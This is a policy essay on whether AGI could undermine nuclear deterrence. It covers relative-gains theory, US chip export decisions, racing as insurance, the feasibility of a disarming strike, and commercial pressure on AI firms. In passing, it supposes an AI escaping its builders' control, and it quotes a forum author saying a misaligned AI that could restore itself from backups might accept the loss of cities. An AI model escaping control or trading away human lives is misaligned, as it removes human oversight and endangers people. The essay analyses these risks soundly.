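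$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+9}\approx 7.7\%$$

Envy this strong makes restraint harder, but a government that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously enough would still pause if its rival did.

### Powell's model and the 6–4 deal

Grieco's $k$ doesn't explain why a state cares about the gap. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced the concern to the constraints states face, instead of assuming it as a preference. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute gains. They first decide whether to cooperate, and then either one can attack. The state that gained more in the first round is economically stronger and so more likely to win. Whether the states can cooperate depends on how much fighting would harm them both.

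The 6–4 deal can illustrate the logic in a simplified form. Suppose the future is worth 30 in total. In peace the two countries split it evenly, and after a war the winner takes it all. If they made no deal, each has an even chance of winning. If they made the deal, A's chance is 60 percent. Let $c$ be what each country loses by fighting. After the deal, A can expect

$$0.6\times 30-c = 18-c$$

from a war and 15 from peace. It therefore attacks if $c$ is less than 3.

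| Cost of war to each side | B's total if it refuses the deal | B's total if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a usable military option) | 3 + 15 = 18 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| 1,000 (nuclear retaliation) | 3 + 15 = 18 | 4 + 15 = 19 |

When war does little damage, B refuses the deal because A would use its larger gain to attack. A may not need to fight, and could instead demand the 17 it would expect from a war. That would leave B with at most 13 of the future and a total of 17, less than the 18 it gets by refusing. When war means nuclear retaliation, A can't gain by attacking, so B takes the deal. B values the same things in both cases, but it would appear to care about relative gains only in the first.

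The result holds even if retaliation isn't certain. If A thinks a war has only a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, A's expected nuclear losses are 10, which is more than enough to deter an attack.

Even if war did little damage, B would accept an equal split. If A handed over 1, each would have 5 and an even chance of winning a war, so neither would attack. Relative gains therefore block lopsided deals much more than balanced ones. Governments can split money this way, but an advance in AI is harder to split because neither side knows beforehand who will make better use of it.

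According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a later article by Powell concluded more generally that a state's concern with relative gains needs explaining. The essay also points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma stops being one if either player can eliminate the other, since there may be no next round. Second-strike capability makes a next round much more likely, so the threat of later punishment can still deter cheating.

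John Mearsheimer, a realist who thinks great powers always seek more power, wrote that relative gains must be states' main concern when they consider cooperating. Keohane and Martin note that later in the same article he accepted that this may not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance because secure second-strike forces are common.

In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other reasons to be sensitive to relative gains. Two plausible reasons are that a richer partner can outbid you for allies, or threaten to cut off supplies you have come to depend on, without risking a war. Nuclear weapons do little to prevent either. They remove the strongest reason for B to refuse the 6–4 deal, but B might still refuse it if it would leave B's hospitals and banks running on A's models.

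### Why secure retaliation should calm the competition

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, explained in 1978 how two states that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. In this situation, called a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes the other less safe. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell each other's offensive and defensive preparations apart.

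Second-strike forces have the same effect as defenses even though they can't stop an attack, because each side can protect what it values most without being able to take it from the other. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that neither superpower could win a nuclear war and that having more warheads than the other brought little political advantage. On this view, a country that can already destroy its rival after being attacked gains little by building more warheads, and it needn't panic if the rival builds more.

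Charles Glaser agrees with other realists that states have to look after themselves, but thinks cooperation is sometimes the best way to do it. He argues that a state with a secure deterrent should avoid building forces that threaten its rival's deterrent, because the rival's response will leave both less secure. He and Steve Fetter applied this argument to China in 2016, concluding that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage from Chinese nuclear retaliation because the effort was unlikely to succeed and would worsen relations.

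Waltz also thought nuclear weapons made their owners much safer. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his judgement that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". His 1979 argument concerned states that feel insecure, so it applies much less to states that don't. But Waltz thought states still needed self-help after the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 2000 he wrote that these weapons had changed how some states provide for their security, but that international politics still had no higher authority.

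This assumes that governments understand deterrence in roughly the same way, which Zatsepina doubts. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" means a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence adversaries by military and other means. A government that thinks like this may treat an advantage in AI as another way to pressure its rivals. She also expects the pursuit of military AI to intensify the security dilemma because each side fears falling behind.

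### The arms race that continued anyway

The superpowers kept competing after both could retaliate, though they should have relaxed if Jervis and Glaser are right. The Soviet Union had a force capable of devastating retaliation by the late 1960s, yet its stockpile grew from about 6,000 warheads in 1965 to about 40,000 in 1986. The United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, made its missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and trailed Soviet submarines. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a programme to defend the whole country against missiles.

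Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that much of this was rational, for three main reasons. Governments can't be sure how many weapons are enough to deter a determined enemy. A secure deterrent may not stay secure, because the other side keeps working on ways to find and destroy it. And nuclear weapons don't remove the fear of losing a conventional war, so states still compete for allies, territory and stronger armies. In a 2006 article, they had calculated that a surprise American strike would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. If that was even roughly right, the Cold War stalemate had not lasted.

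In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that many American leaders considered the nuclear balance delicate and thought the United States could improve its position by competing where its technology was best. Even arms control could help it do so. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, so the competition shifted from quantity towards quality, which favoured the Americans. Green and Austin Long have also argued that Soviet leaders took American improvements seriously and worried about the survival of their own forces.

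Defenders of the nuclear revolution reply that leaders can compete for bad reasons. American politicians campaigned on a missile gap that didn't exist. The air force, army and navy each wanted their own nuclear weapons, and contractors and members of Congress wanted the work. Jervis regarded mutual vulnerability as a fact that planning could not change, and thought American strategy often failed to accept it. After decades of spending, neither superpower was confident enough in a disarming first strike to try one.

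The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jervis and Glaser describe what states should do if they understand their situation, while Green gives good evidence of what leaders thought and did. The Cold War record favours Green, Lieber and Press on how states will behave, so Washington and Beijing probably won't stop competing in AI merely because both have nuclear-armed submarines. But the record doesn't establish that competing made the United States or the Soviet Union safer. No war tested the extra weapons, and the Soviet fear that Green and Long describe could have made one more likely.

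If deterrence survives AGI, one of Lieber and Press's reasons also no longer applies in principle, because AI doesn't make the nuclear stalemate reversible. Officials may still fear that it will, and would then behave much as their Cold War predecessors did. The reason based on conventional war still holds in full.

### The H200 decision

American controls on chip exports are the clearest attempt to limit a rival's gains from AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The next month the administration barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. American companies lost sales, which the government accepted because it expected the Chinese to lose more.

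On 8 December 2025 Trump partly reversed the policy by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the raw computing speed of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and their successors remained off limits. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

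In this sale, the United States resembles country B, which has to decide whether to accept a deal that benefits it but might benefit its rival more. The United States gets money, and China gets computing power for companies that are short of it.

Jervis and Glaser's theory makes the sale look fairly reasonable. If a stronger Chinese AI industry can't threaten American survival, the US government can treat the sale as an ordinary trade-off between its lead and the income. The sale may also make China a little less fearful. Lieber and Press's argument makes the sale look more reckless, since the same chips could help China design drones or analyse sonar recordings for use in a war over Taiwan. Their argument also implies that the original controls were sensible, even though both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

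The US government still cared about relative gains, though. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026 capped Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required sellers to show that American buyers would not face shortages. The cap explicitly limits relative gains, because China may buy more only if Americans do.

Supporters of the sale did not necessarily think China would gain more, either. Some argued that Chinese developers who used Nvidia's chips and software would stay dependent on them, and that Huawei would lose customers it needed to improve its own chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made this argument for selling the H20 in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If he was right, selling chips improves the American position.

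Beijing seems to have taken the danger of dependence seriously. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents that H200s were not permitted, and had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. China was hesitating over a purchase that would have given its developers much more computing power. Grieco's objection explains this more easily than Powell's model does, because the worry was more about supplies and the future of China's own chip industry than about an American attack.

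The decision is still weak evidence about what nuclear deterrence does to competition. Trump did not cite deterrence to justify the sale. Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and the two governments had recently agreed to a trade truce after China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Domestic politics could also explain the original controls, since few members of Congress want to look soft on China. The decision does suggest that the American government has only limited concern about China's relative gains. An administration that expected second place in AI to mean subjugation would be unlikely to give up part of its lead for a quarter of the sale price.

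Chips are also a difficult case for Jervis's theory. Secure retaliation gives the defender the advantage, but the same chip can train a model to fold proteins or guide missiles, so neither government can tell from a purchase what the other intends. Jervis thought that states in this position still face a security dilemma, though each may be able to protect itself without threatening the other. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can help by giving states information, so that they don't have to plan for the worst case. For AI, inspectors might be able to confirm which data centres were doing military work, but only if both governments let them in.

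### Taiwan, conventional forces and third countries

The 6–4 example also helps identify the disputes in which relative gains still matter. If war would do almost no damage, accepting the deal lowers B's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so B loses about a tenth of the value of whatever the two countries might fight over. The deal itself is worth 1 more to B than refusing, so B should refuse only if what is in dispute is worth more than 10. Nuclear weapons can take B's territory and government out of the dispute, which may reduce the stakes from 30 to 8 or 12. Whether B should take the deal then depends on how much it values what is still in dispute and on whether the other side believes a war over it would stay conventional.

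Taiwan is the largest of these remaining stakes. An American threat to risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Taiwan is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on Los Angeles itself. Cold War strategists noticed that a stable nuclear balance could make limited wars more tempting if each side expected the other to avoid escalation. They called this the stability–instability paradox. If Chinese leaders think this way, they will ignore the risk of nuclear war when deciding whether to attack, and a modest advantage in AI-assisted targeting could matter a great deal. In that case, the United States has good reason to refuse China technology that would mainly help it fight over Taiwan, even in exchange for something valuable.

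The same applies to conventional forces generally. A government that sells its rival better software for coordinating drones can't rely on nuclear deterrence for protection, because it may not be willing to use nuclear weapons if the rival sends those drones over a disputed reef. Military gains also tend to be relative. If AI doubles the accuracy of both countries' missiles, they can't both become twice as likely to win.

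This is sometimes true of influence over third countries as well. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses a theory of bargaining to argue that whenever states divide a fixed good, a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which India signed even though it reaffirmed a line that left India with less than it wanted. Similarly, if the United States and China both want a naval base in the same harbour, only one is likely to get it. But a customer in Nairobi can use an American model for some jobs and a Chinese one for others, and the market may grow for both.

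## Racing as insurance in case nuclear deterrence fails

A government can believe that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AGI and still want to race, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will let the leading country disarm its rivals, whoever comes second has a 10 percent chance of ending up at the leader's mercy. A lead could therefore be very valuable if deterrence fails, even if it is worth little otherwise.

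### The break-even condition

Insurance can cost more than it is worth, and the price here is the risk that hurried development adds. Let $p$ be the chance that deterrence fails, $r$ the amount by which racing cuts a country's chance of coming second, and $L$ the loss from being second once deterrence has failed. Let $d$ be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, and $D$ the harm that the catastrophe would do. As insurance, racing pays when

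$$p \times r \times L > d \times D$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 percent, $r$ is 30 percentage points, $L$ is 1 and $D$ is 9. The left side is then 0.03, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.33 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. In the report's first example, racing added two percentage points, about six times that limit.

| $p$ | $r$ | $L$ | $D$ | Most added risk that racing can justify |
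|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 1 | 9 | 0.33 points |
| 1% | 30 points | 1 | 9 | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 1 | 9 | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 30 points | 4.5 | 9 | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 30 points | 9 | 9 | 3 points |
| 30% | 30 points | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 points |

Racing is the better choice in the last two rows, even if it adds two percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship would be as bad as human extinction can reasonably favor racing if they see a 10 percent chance that deterrence fails. So can someone who thinks it would be half as bad but puts the chance at 30 percent. The third row assumes that the rival speeds up in response, so racing barely changes who comes first.

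Advocates can't justify racing just by pointing to a small chance of an enormous loss, because racing also carries such a chance if people lose control of AGI. Anyone who takes a 1 percent chance of failed deterrence seriously also has to take seriously a 0.1 percentage point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

The condition also favors racing because it assumes that the first country could control an AI strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. If there is a 30 percent chance that such a system would escape its builder's control, coming first protects a country only 70 percent of the time, and the 0.33 points in the first row fall to 0.23.

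Finally, $p$ depends on how far behind the second country is. A rival with a five-year lead poses a very different threat from one with a three-month lead, and much of the disagreement over whether deterrence will survive is about the size of the lead.

### The difficulty of finding everything

Fearon doubts that a disarming first strike would work because it would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. An AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about events that have never happened, and it would be very hard to tell a good forecast from a badly misleading one.

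The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder in many ways, such as building decoys. If new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, Russia into Lake Baikal and China into Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Fear that American missile defences would undermine its deterrent seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead over a very long distance without meeting an interceptor. Hacking a rival's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

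Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, draws a more general argument from computer science. Lin (2025) explains its two parts in a review of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, sensors break and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. More data can't supply that theory, because nobody knows how far to trust the new data either. Second, each additional source makes it harder to compute a single picture that fits them all. If satellites spot 100 trucks, each either a missile launcher or a decoy, there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations, more than $10^{30}$. A computer can sort the trucks one at a time if each can be identified on its own, but not if the evidence about each depends on what the others are.

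Lin points out that this second result applies to the worst case. Real battlefields may be easier, and a computer can often find an approximate answer quickly. This objection is fair for most military purposes but much weaker for a disarming strike, because finding 95 percent of China's weapons would still leave it with about 31 warheads. The defender would also be trying to create the worst case, probably with AI of its own.

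Geist expects countries to keep finding new ways to hide their nuclear forces. A country knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures on them, while an attacker has to guess. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew low, jammed the signals and scattered strips of metal to confuse the radar operators. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and mobile missile launchers are still very hard to find.

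### What a large AI lead could change

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that disarming a major nuclear power has been out of reach, but he thinks the obstacle is cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs \$10 million, missile defence is uneconomical. Defence would have the advantage if AI cut the price of the interceptor to \$100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid \$1 million per missile.

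Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example requires a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a defence usually needs several interceptors per missile. Even a tenfold cut looks difficult from the company accounts he uses. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale thinks there is room for this, since a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over \$100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

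With cheap enough hardware, a leader could cover the sky with radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, add lasers that can detect objects up to 200 metres below the surface, and use underwater drones to follow any submarines it found. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale considers an attack without warning in peacetime the most feasible. Mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could land in under ten minutes, while the target country's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response.

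The attacker would then try to shoot down whatever survived. According to Pimpale, the United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If China launched its 31 remaining warheads without decoys and the United States fired all 44 interceptors, about 11 warheads would get through. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead, about 250 in all, would give the United States a roughly 95 percent chance of stopping every warhead, if the failures were independent. A superpower could afford 250 interceptors, but if China added ten convincing decoys per warhead, the United States would need more than 2,700.

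History also gives some reason to doubt that nuclear forces have been safe from attack. Pimpale reports that a secret 1983 American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. If he is right, the Soviet deterrent depended partly on American caution.

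*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a large lead in AI would probably not let the United States disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its forces in time. Russia has far more warheads but very little AI, so it might keep its deterrent for years and still decline until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. The post also gives reasons to doubt missile defence. Because nobody knows where a missile will take off, interceptors in orbit have to cover the whole planet, and the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18.

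In a reply to a comment, the post's author adds that a government's values affect how large a lead it would need before it attacked. A government that cared about its civilians would want near certainty that no retaliatory strike could get through. A more callous government, or a misaligned AI that could restore itself from backups, might accept the loss of several cities.

The two sides disagree most about whether the attacker or the defender adapts faster. Geist expects the defender to stay ahead because hiding is easier than finding. Pimpale expects the attacker to win because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure sooner. He estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead to build a disarming capability, and that the United States now leads China by seven months. If that gap lasts, China would have similar AI well before the United States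 could finish the satellites and interceptors. A country a few months behind therefore seems to face a small $p$, perhaps a few percent at most, though one that fell five years behind would have good reason to be afraid.

### Nuclear forces and Chinese fears in 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says nuclear powers are responding to new dangers by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. In March, President Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge France's nuclear arsenal. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. The United States is working on Golden Dome, the national missile defence that Trump announced in January 2025.

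The end of New START has two opposite effects on $p$. Russia and the United States can now add warheads whenever they think their deterrents are in danger, which makes a disarming strike harder. But an attacker can add them too, and without agreed limits each side is less sure what the other is building.

China has been expanding its forces anyway. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, according to Zhang, and in July it tested a long-range missile launched from a submarine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. China has about 620 warheads in total, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed.

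Stanciuc was summarising a *New York Times* investigation published on 23 November, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces find, track and destroy China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States shorten its decision process, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for Chinese missiles to survive. China is also testing AI that would help its own missiles evade defences.

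These studies are good evidence that people in the Chinese military are worried, but much weaker evidence that the worry is correct. Military researchers everywhere have reasons to emphasise threats, and a faster American decision wouldn't by itself reveal where a Chinese submarine was. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the two countries' nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does.

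The Chinese studies also discuss whether an American lead would endanger Chinese missiles, while the American insurance argument depends on a Chinese lead endangering the American deterrent. That is harder to imagine. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles in silos, so China would have to use 400 of its 620 warheads to aim just one at each, and it would still have to deal with American submarines and bombers. More warheads, cheap drones and better hacking could change this, and Pimpale notes that China's industrial strength would help it in a long contest. Still, an American estimate of $p$ should be lower than a Chinese one, so the argument gives China a better reason to race than it gives the United States.

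### Other ways to insure

Racing tries to ensure that the country isn't second. A government could instead make second place less dangerous by strengthening its deterrent. Suppose a country that doesn't race has a 40 percent chance of coming second. With $p$ at 10 percent and $L$ at 1, its expected loss is

$$0.10\times 0.40\times 1=0.04$$

Racing cuts the chance of coming second to 10 percent, which reduces the expected loss by 0.03. If better-protected nuclear forces cut $p$ to 2 percent instead, the expected loss falls by 0.032, with no added risk of losing control of an AI. Once $p$ is 2 percent, racing reduces the expected loss by only another 0.006, which can justify less than 0.07 percentage points of added catastrophe risk.

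Much of this protection comes from hiding, moving and dispersing weapons in the usual ways. Fearon also suggests isolating nuclear command systems more strictly and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must be sent by radio. These measures cost money, and a government can't be sure they would stop an attack nobody has thought of. But racing can't guarantee protection from such an attack either, because the rival might still win the race.

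Other measures to protect deterrence would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, discuss letting more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not delay retaliation, and "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. A weak state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. That would be a reason to invest in the safer measures early.

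Staying a close follower is another form of insurance. The forum post concludes that a deterrent gives a country time, and that the country needs its own AI to use that time. The country doesn't need to be first. If a disarming capability takes at least two years to build, a follower that is seven months behind can copy the sensors, find their weaknesses and change its own forces before the leader is ready. To stay that close, a country needs chips, researchers and good intelligence about the leader, but it can keep more of its safety work than if it were trying to win.

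This strategy of following the leader fails if the gap grows. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how that could happen even without self-improving AI. A leader's products attract more users, whose data improve the products, and its profits pay for infrastructure that the follower can't afford. After some point, the follower can no longer contest the lead. A government that relies on following therefore has to decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate, and speed up if the gap exceeds that limit. This argument supports speed only for a country that is falling behind, so it is not a general case for racing.

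The most developed alternative comes from *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to take a similar approach to AGI by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

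An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, says the plan includes a Strategic AI Response Agency and an intelligence centre that would watch for dangerous military uses of AI. The post doubts that new agencies would make the government faster, or that protecting so much infrastructure would be cheap. Its main objection is that AI, unlike a nuclear warhead, may improve itself. A country might withstand the arrival of AGI and then find its rival pulling further ahead every month. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but a weaker one if the country also stays close behind the leader, which the strategy does not prevent the United States from doing.

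Mueller examined the costs of protection in an earlier chapter in the same collection as Fearon's. A government has to pay for most defences in advance, and an attacker can look for whichever weak point remains. But these defences add little to a country's power to attack, so they give its rivals less reason to be afraid than racing does.

### How racing can bring on the danger

Mueller mainly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and their beliefs may be wrong. If Chinese leaders think that AGI will let the United States disarm them, they may attack American data centres or sabotage American AI projects even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. He doesn't think such an attack is inevitable. China might prefer to follow and copy, and might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

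Some evidence from exercises supports his concern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of a series of RAND exercises in which participants advise the US government after AGI has apparently arrived. Participants who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Real officials might be more careful than participants in a game.

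Pimpale, who takes the technical threat more seriously than Mueller does, also expects trouble before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Countries afraid of such a strike would build more warheads, give themselves less time to decide, rely more on launching missiles at the first warning, and target each other's satellites and chip supplies. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a war.

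Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a country would hold back because it would expect its rivals to disable its project. This could protect the country in second place without requiring it to race. But the rivals would have to judge correctly when a project had become dangerous, and a limited cyberattack could grow into a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive attack.

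The break-even condition leaves out this danger. Let $w$ be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a nuclear war, and $N$ the harm from one. Racing then pays only when

$$p \times r \times L > d \times D + w \times N$$

In the first row of the table, the insurance is worth 0.03. If racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of nuclear war, and such a war would be half as bad as the catastrophe ($N$ = 4.5), the added danger of war subtracts 0.0225 from that value. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.08 percentage points of catastrophe risk. These figures are invented, but they show how a small increase in a rival's fear can cancel most of the value of the insurance.

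Coming first wouldn't end that fear. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins the race, because countries behind in it will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. The winner would have to live through that period too, so $r$ overstates how much winning protects it.

Mueller advises a country ahead of an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military power. He admits the US government has limited control over this, since AI companies have strong reasons to make big promises to investors. But when a president says that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese officials who already fear for their missiles have less reason to believe an American lead would be safe for them.

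## Commercial and prestige motives for moving fast

If officials in Washington and Beijing agreed that AGI would not end either country's vulnerability to the other's nuclear missiles, they might stop urging their companies to hurry, but the companies would still have their own reasons to move fast. An AI developer competes for customers, capital, staff and chips, and it can lose all of these to a competitor even if nuclear deterrence survives. In Gan's model, three laboratories raced dangerously for a commercial prize without any foreign rival.

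### Investors, customers and lenders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at \$83 each, raising about \$81 billion in the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price rose 17 percent that day, which valued the company at roughly \$1.75 trillion. These figures imply about 18 billion shares in total, so Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of them.

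The price has since fallen below \$83, within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), and then risen to about 45 percent above it by 4 December (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). With 18 billion shares, that 45 percent is a difference of about \$670 billion in market value within about two weeks.

A textbook formula helps explain such swings. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $D$ next year, the payments will grow at a rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a return of $r$. The company is then worth

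$$V=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

If $r$ is 10 percent and $g$ is 8 percent, the company is worth 50 times $D$. If investors lower their estimate of $g$ to 7 percent, it is worth 33 times $D$, a third less. Real companies are more complicated, but most of the value of a fast-growing one comes from profits far in the future. A developer that slowed down alone could therefore lose much more in market value than it lost in sales. Many of its researchers are paid partly in shares, so a lower share price would also make it easier for competitors to hire them away.

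But Anthropic has just raised \$81 billion, so it can afford to slow down for a while. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public interest against profit. They can put safety first, though customers might still leave if the company slows down.

OpenAI has less room to slow down. It took in \$10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of \$10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits \$10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about \$50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If OpenAI slowed down alone, it would save some training costs, but it would still have to pay for computing power it had already contracted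 for and ask investors to cover its losses while competitors' products improved.

OpenAI said in August, after the Hugging Face attack, that it would slow its model development. Its revenue was flat that autumn, but Anthropic was competing hard for the same customers, so OpenAI's caution may not have been the reason. Even so, an executive at another company might hesitate to slow development.

The companies that own the data centres are under pressure too. In November the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over \$300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, the interest would be over \$15 billion a year, which the companies would owe even if their data centres were half empty. If one developer cuts back on training, its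 cloud supplier has to find another customer for the computing power, which may well be a competitor that hasn't slowed down.

Lenders could also slow everyone down. If they stopped financing data centres, every developer would have to cut back at about the same time, without any agreement. That would be an unreliable safety measure, though, because a company short of money might cut its safety research before its products.

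### How companies use the story of a race with China

AI companies also want government contracts and light regulation, and the threat of losing to China helps them argue for both. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examines this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and again with colleagues in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and also argues this in an article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*.

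One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so his company could keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including as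 a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

This is good evidence that companies use the threat to get things they want anyway. It doesn't show that they invented the threat, because a claim can be both profitable and true. Anthropic and Nvidia also draw opposite conclusions from the same threat, each in line with its own interests. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

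Companies did not spread the story alone. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers and officials who feared what AGI could do, several of them from institutions funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. (The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.) *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on government officials and policy commentators, who see AI as central to national security and to an ideological contest. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies a broader "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building AI.

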